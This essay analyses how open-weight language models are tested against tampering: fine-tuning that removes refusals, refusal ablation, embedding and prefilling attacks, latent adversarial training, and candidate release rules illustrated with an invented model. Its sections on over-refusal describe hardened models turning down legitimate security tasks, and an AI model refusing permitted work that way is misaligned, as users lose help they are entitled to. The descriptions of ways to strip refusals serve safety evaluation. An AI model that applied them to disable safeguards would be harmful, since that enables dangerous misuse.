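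Their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. To remove refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist questions. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

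The biology training made a large difference on some tests. The released gpt-oss model scored 0 on long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered model beat the approximate expert score of 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The main comparison was with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

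After the hacking training, scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of the more realistic network exercises without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

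OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small marginal risk, and this contributed to the company's decision to release it. Their evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. They did not fine-tune the competing open models, which probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. On the other hand, they had limited training data and simple tools, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. A better-equipped attacker might make the model more dangerous than they did.

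OpenAI used fine-tuning in these tests, not embedding attacks. This hardly weakens the tests, because an embedding attack has few refusals left to remove once a model almost never refuses, and adding a few vectors is a poor way to teach a model new skills.

### What other developers report and what governments ask for

Tests like this are rare. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the gpt-oss report described a tampering test. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a few sentences, but none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they reported.

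Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in stages in October 2026, starting with a hosted preview. During the preview, it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities try to misuse a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. This resembles OpenAI's approach in one respect, since testers learn more about an altered model from a less restricted version. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral published the weights on October 29, after three weeks of extra training.

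In its announcement of the weights, Mistral reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure is useful for judging the unaltered model, but it does not predict how the model will behave after tampering. In Young's tests, ablation took Gemma-4-31B from refusing most harmful prompts to refusing almost none.

When Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on December 1, it mainly emphasized speed, cost and scores on coding and office work. Those scores don't measure tampering either, but they show how quickly the baseline for marginal risk rises. Ergo scored 74.2% on the coding test DeepSWE, second to the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro at 77.9%. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2, a much older member of the same family. A developer who repeated OpenAI's comparison today would find a small marginal risk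 even for a more capable model.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that a safe release depends on whether society is ready for the model as well as on the model itself. The company favours staged releases and support for defenders, and wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

Official guidance does not single out embedding attacks. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, and its safety chapter covers only models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under the code, developers should have safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. How robust the safeguards should be depends partly on how the developer distributes the model. Evaluators should also draw out a model's abilities about as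 well as realistic attackers could, which is close to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

US policy has been more permissive. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict their release yet. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open releases. Neither document makes resistance to tampering a condition of release.

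### Would a pass be enough, and is one needed?

Fine-tuning can still remove refusals from a model that passes an embedding test, and larger models seem no safer. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 a StrongREJECT score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3 reached 0.86 with 32 billion parameters and 0.81 with 8 billion.

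Resistance to embedding attacks protects a model only against people who would not or could not use another kind of attack, and there are probably very few of them. A safety test doesn't have to cover every danger, and a car has to pass a brake test even though good brakes don't prevent a burst tyre. But brakes and tyres fail independently, whereas an attacker who finds one method blocked will choose another.

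A model can fail the test and still be safe to release. OpenAI removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals and still judged the release acceptable, because the altered model could do little that other models couldn't. A tiny model that gets basic chemistry wrong would be even less of a concern, however easily an embedding attack made it comply.

This argument is weaker for harms that require little ability from the model. Almost any language model can write a threatening letter, so a test of advanced biology would miss that risk, and refusals may be the only safeguard inside the model. But people who want such letters can already download thousands of models with weakened or missing refusals, and those would remain available even if a new model resisted embedding attacks.

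Resistance to embedding attacks would also not prevent misuse of a dangerous skill that the model doesn't refuse to use. Mistral's preview solved 93% of the 40 hacking exercises in a benchmark called Cybench. Because defenders need such work too, the company advertises that the model will do it. Someone with bad intentions can often present the same task as defence.

### Arguments about the test itself

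One objection is that a pass would give people false confidence. A developer could call its model tamper-resistant after a test that left out fine-tuning and ablation, and many readers wouldn't notice. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tampering tests, developers may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. The best reply is to require a narrower label, such as "resisted this embedding attack at this budget", and report the fine-tuning result next to it. That would largely solve the problem, but the pass would look unimportant if fine-tuning attacks succeeded 90% of the time.

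The result also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. Suppose a model passes if attacks succeed on less than 10% of requests, and each attempt on any request has an independent 0.5% chance of success. The expected success rate is 9.5% with 20 attempts per request and 18.2% with 40, so the same model would pass the first test and fail the second.

A regulator could fix the attack budget, just as crash tests fix the speed of the car. This would make results comparable, but attackers don't have to respect the limit. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A test with a budget below what an ordinary attacker can afford measures very little. A fixed budget also gives developers a known target to train against.

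Hardening can also make a model less useful. Two of the defences that Hossain and colleagues applied to Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut accuracy on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test from 38–46% to 7–9%. Harmful fine-tuning still produced average StrongREJECT scores of at least 0.70. The public TAR model left out the requested letter in 22% of its answers to multiple-choice questions. A grader that accepted answers without the letter raised its score only from 18% to 24%.

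This objection to embedding tests is weaker than it looks. Those defences target fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training is closer to a defence against embedding attacks, and the version of Llama 3 hardened with it still scored at least 40%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. When Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences on three models, the loss of ability shrank in five of the six cases.

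A hardened model may also refuse legitimate requests, which a knowledge test can miss. In one cybersecurity test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral reports that its preview scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Those refusals are unrelated to embedding attacks, but they show how much useful work a cautious model can turn down. Unless an embedding test is paired with a matching test on harmless requests, a model that refuses everything would score well.

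The best argument for embedding tests is that a failure is informative even if a pass isn't. If a developer claims that its model cannot produce harmful text whatever the input, a single successful embedding attack disproves the claim, as happened with circuit breakers in 2024. Fine-tuning would have exposed a weakness too, but it would have tested a different claim, because a defence against hostile inputs isn't claimed to survive a change to the weights. An embedding attack is therefore a good way to check what a developer says about input attacks, but a failure doesn't show that the model is too dangerous to release.

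Deterrence is a weak argument for requiring resistance to embedding attacks, because these attacks take more skill than the alternatives, and anyone deterred could run Heretic instead. It would be a strong argument for making altered copies harder to find or for blocking prefilling. Closing those easier routes might deter some attackers, since many people give up when something takes effort, and a safeguard can be worthwhile without stopping everyone.

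Because embedding attacks can reproduce any text attack, a model that resisted all of them would also resist every text attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Tests can't establish this, because a failed search doesn't prove that no harmful vector exists. But developers can still use embedding attacks in training, which could help people who never download the weights.

### Training against continuous attacks

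In adversarial training, the developer attacks a model during training so that it learns to withstand the attack. This is slow with text attacks, because a gradient-guided text search takes thousands of forward passes and the developer would have to repeat it for many examples throughout training. An attack on embeddings can follow the gradient directly, so around ten steps may be enough.

Let e be the embeddings of a harmful request and δ a small change to them. The training minimises

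(average over requests of max L_refuse(θ, e + δ)) + λ · L_ability(θ),

where the maximum covers every δ of size ε or less. L_refuse is low when the model refuses, and L_ability is low when it answers ordinary requests well. The program first looks for the δ that does most to break the refusal, and then adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway. The constant λ sets how much weight the ordinary requests get. Without that term, the easiest solution would be to refuse everything.

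Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) tried this on five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The models became much more resistant to three kinds of text attack, including GCG, although the training used no text attacks. Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds δ to the model's activations instead. Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) found that it protected a model better than training directly against GCG and took far less computing.

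This success is a little surprising given the size limit. If the nearest other token is at a distance of 1 from a word's embedding and ε is 0.1, the training never covers swapping that word for another. The formula doesn't guarantee protection against text attacks, so that protection has to be checked by experiment. It also doesn't guarantee protection against the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, which has no size limit.

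Later results suggest that the protection against text attacks is only partial. In *MixAT*, Dékány and colleagues (2025) attacked each model in several ways and counted a request as broken if any attack worked. They reported that earlier defences failed on more than 50% of requests by this measure. Their own training, which combined embedding attacks with rewritten text prompts, brought the figure below 20%. Embedding attacks therefore seem to be a useful part of training but a poor substitute for the text attacks that people use.

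Training against continuous attacks would benefit users of hosted models most. The operator keeps the weights, so an attacker cannot fall back on ablation, and better resistance to text attacks makes an important kind of attack harder. On an open model, an attacker can still use Heretic for ablation, which LAT did nothing to stop. A company that offers both hosted and open versions of a model has a good reason to do this training, but mainly for the hosted version.

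### Three possible rules

A regulator, or a developer setting its own policy, could choose between at least three rules:

- **A pass mark for embedding attacks.** The attack must succeed on no more than 10% of harmful requests.
- **Tests at every level.** The same 10% limit applies to attacks on the prompt, the activations and the weights. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for evaluations at these three levels before release, though not for this pass mark.
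- **A limit on ability.** Testers remove the refusals, train the model to be as dangerous as they can make it, and measure what it can do. The altered model must score below 50% on a test of dangerous biology, the level at which experts expect it to give novices meaningful help.

Consider an invented model called Heron, with these scores:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled without an attack | 2% |
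| With prefilling | 6% |
| With an embedding attack | 8% |
| After refusal ablation | 74% |
| After fine-tuning | 91% |
| Dangerous-biology score of the fully altered model | 34% |
| Same score for the best open model already available, altered in the same way | 33% |

Heron passes the embedding rule with 8%, even though fine-tuning it gets answers to 91% of harmful requests. It fails the rule that tests every level because ablation and fine-tuning both succeed far too often. It passes the ability limit with 34% and adds only one point to what attackers can already get from another model.

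The embedding rule can allow a dangerous release or block a low-risk one. If Heron's biology score were 60% and nothing else changed, the rule would still allow the release, although an attacker could fine-tune the model and get dangerous help. If the score stayed at 34% but the embedding attack always succeeded, the rule would block a model that adds almost nothing to the risk.

Testing every level removes the first error but makes the second much more common. In the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 for each of the 21 models. No single answer can score more than 1, so each model must have complied with more than 74% of the requests. All 21 would fail a 10% limit, including a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With today's safeguards, the rule would effectively ban open-weight models, whether or not they were dangerous.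 The tests are still worth running without a pass mark, because they would show users and regulators how much protection a model's refusals provide, and a developer could no longer rely on its best result.

The ability limit comes closest to measuring what matters, and only it, of the three, would give sensible results for all these versions of Heron. It also changes what helps a developer pass. Stronger refusals don't help, because the testers remove them. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data might, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests, but only if the filtering is thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

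But measuring ability is harder than counting refusals. If Heron's biology test had 100 questions, a score of 34% would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the true figure could be as high as 43%. Attackers may also find better methods after the release, when the developer can no longer respond. A cautious developer might add another 10 points for this, which would take Heron to 53%, above the limit. With 400 questions, the margin of error would fall to about 5 points and the total to just under 49%, so Heron would pass.

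The testers should also give the model tools. Casper and colleagues note that a model that has learned nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A test without a browser or documents could therefore make a filtered model look safer than it is.

If a regulator replaced the fixed limit with a purely marginal one, risk could keep rising without any release breaking the rule. Suppose the rule allowed any model that scores no more than 2 points above the best one already available. Heron, at 34%, would pass easily. If each later release scored 2 points higher than the last, the eighth would reach 50%, and all eight would be allowed. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual climb and recommend considering absolute risk alongside marginal risk.

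No single ability score covers every harm. A developer would need separate limits for hacking and other serious dangers, and would have to deal with harassment and fraud by other means, since even weak models can help with those. Someone also has to set each limit. OpenAI used its own definition of "High", and a company that sets its own limit has an incentive not to set it too low.

Embedding attacks can still play a modest part under the ability limit, as a check on the testers' work. If Heron scored 45% on the biology test with optimised vectors, but the fully altered model scored only 34%, the fine-tuning must have damaged the model or failed to bring out its full ability. The testers would then have to treat 45% as the minimum estimate of that ability and try again.
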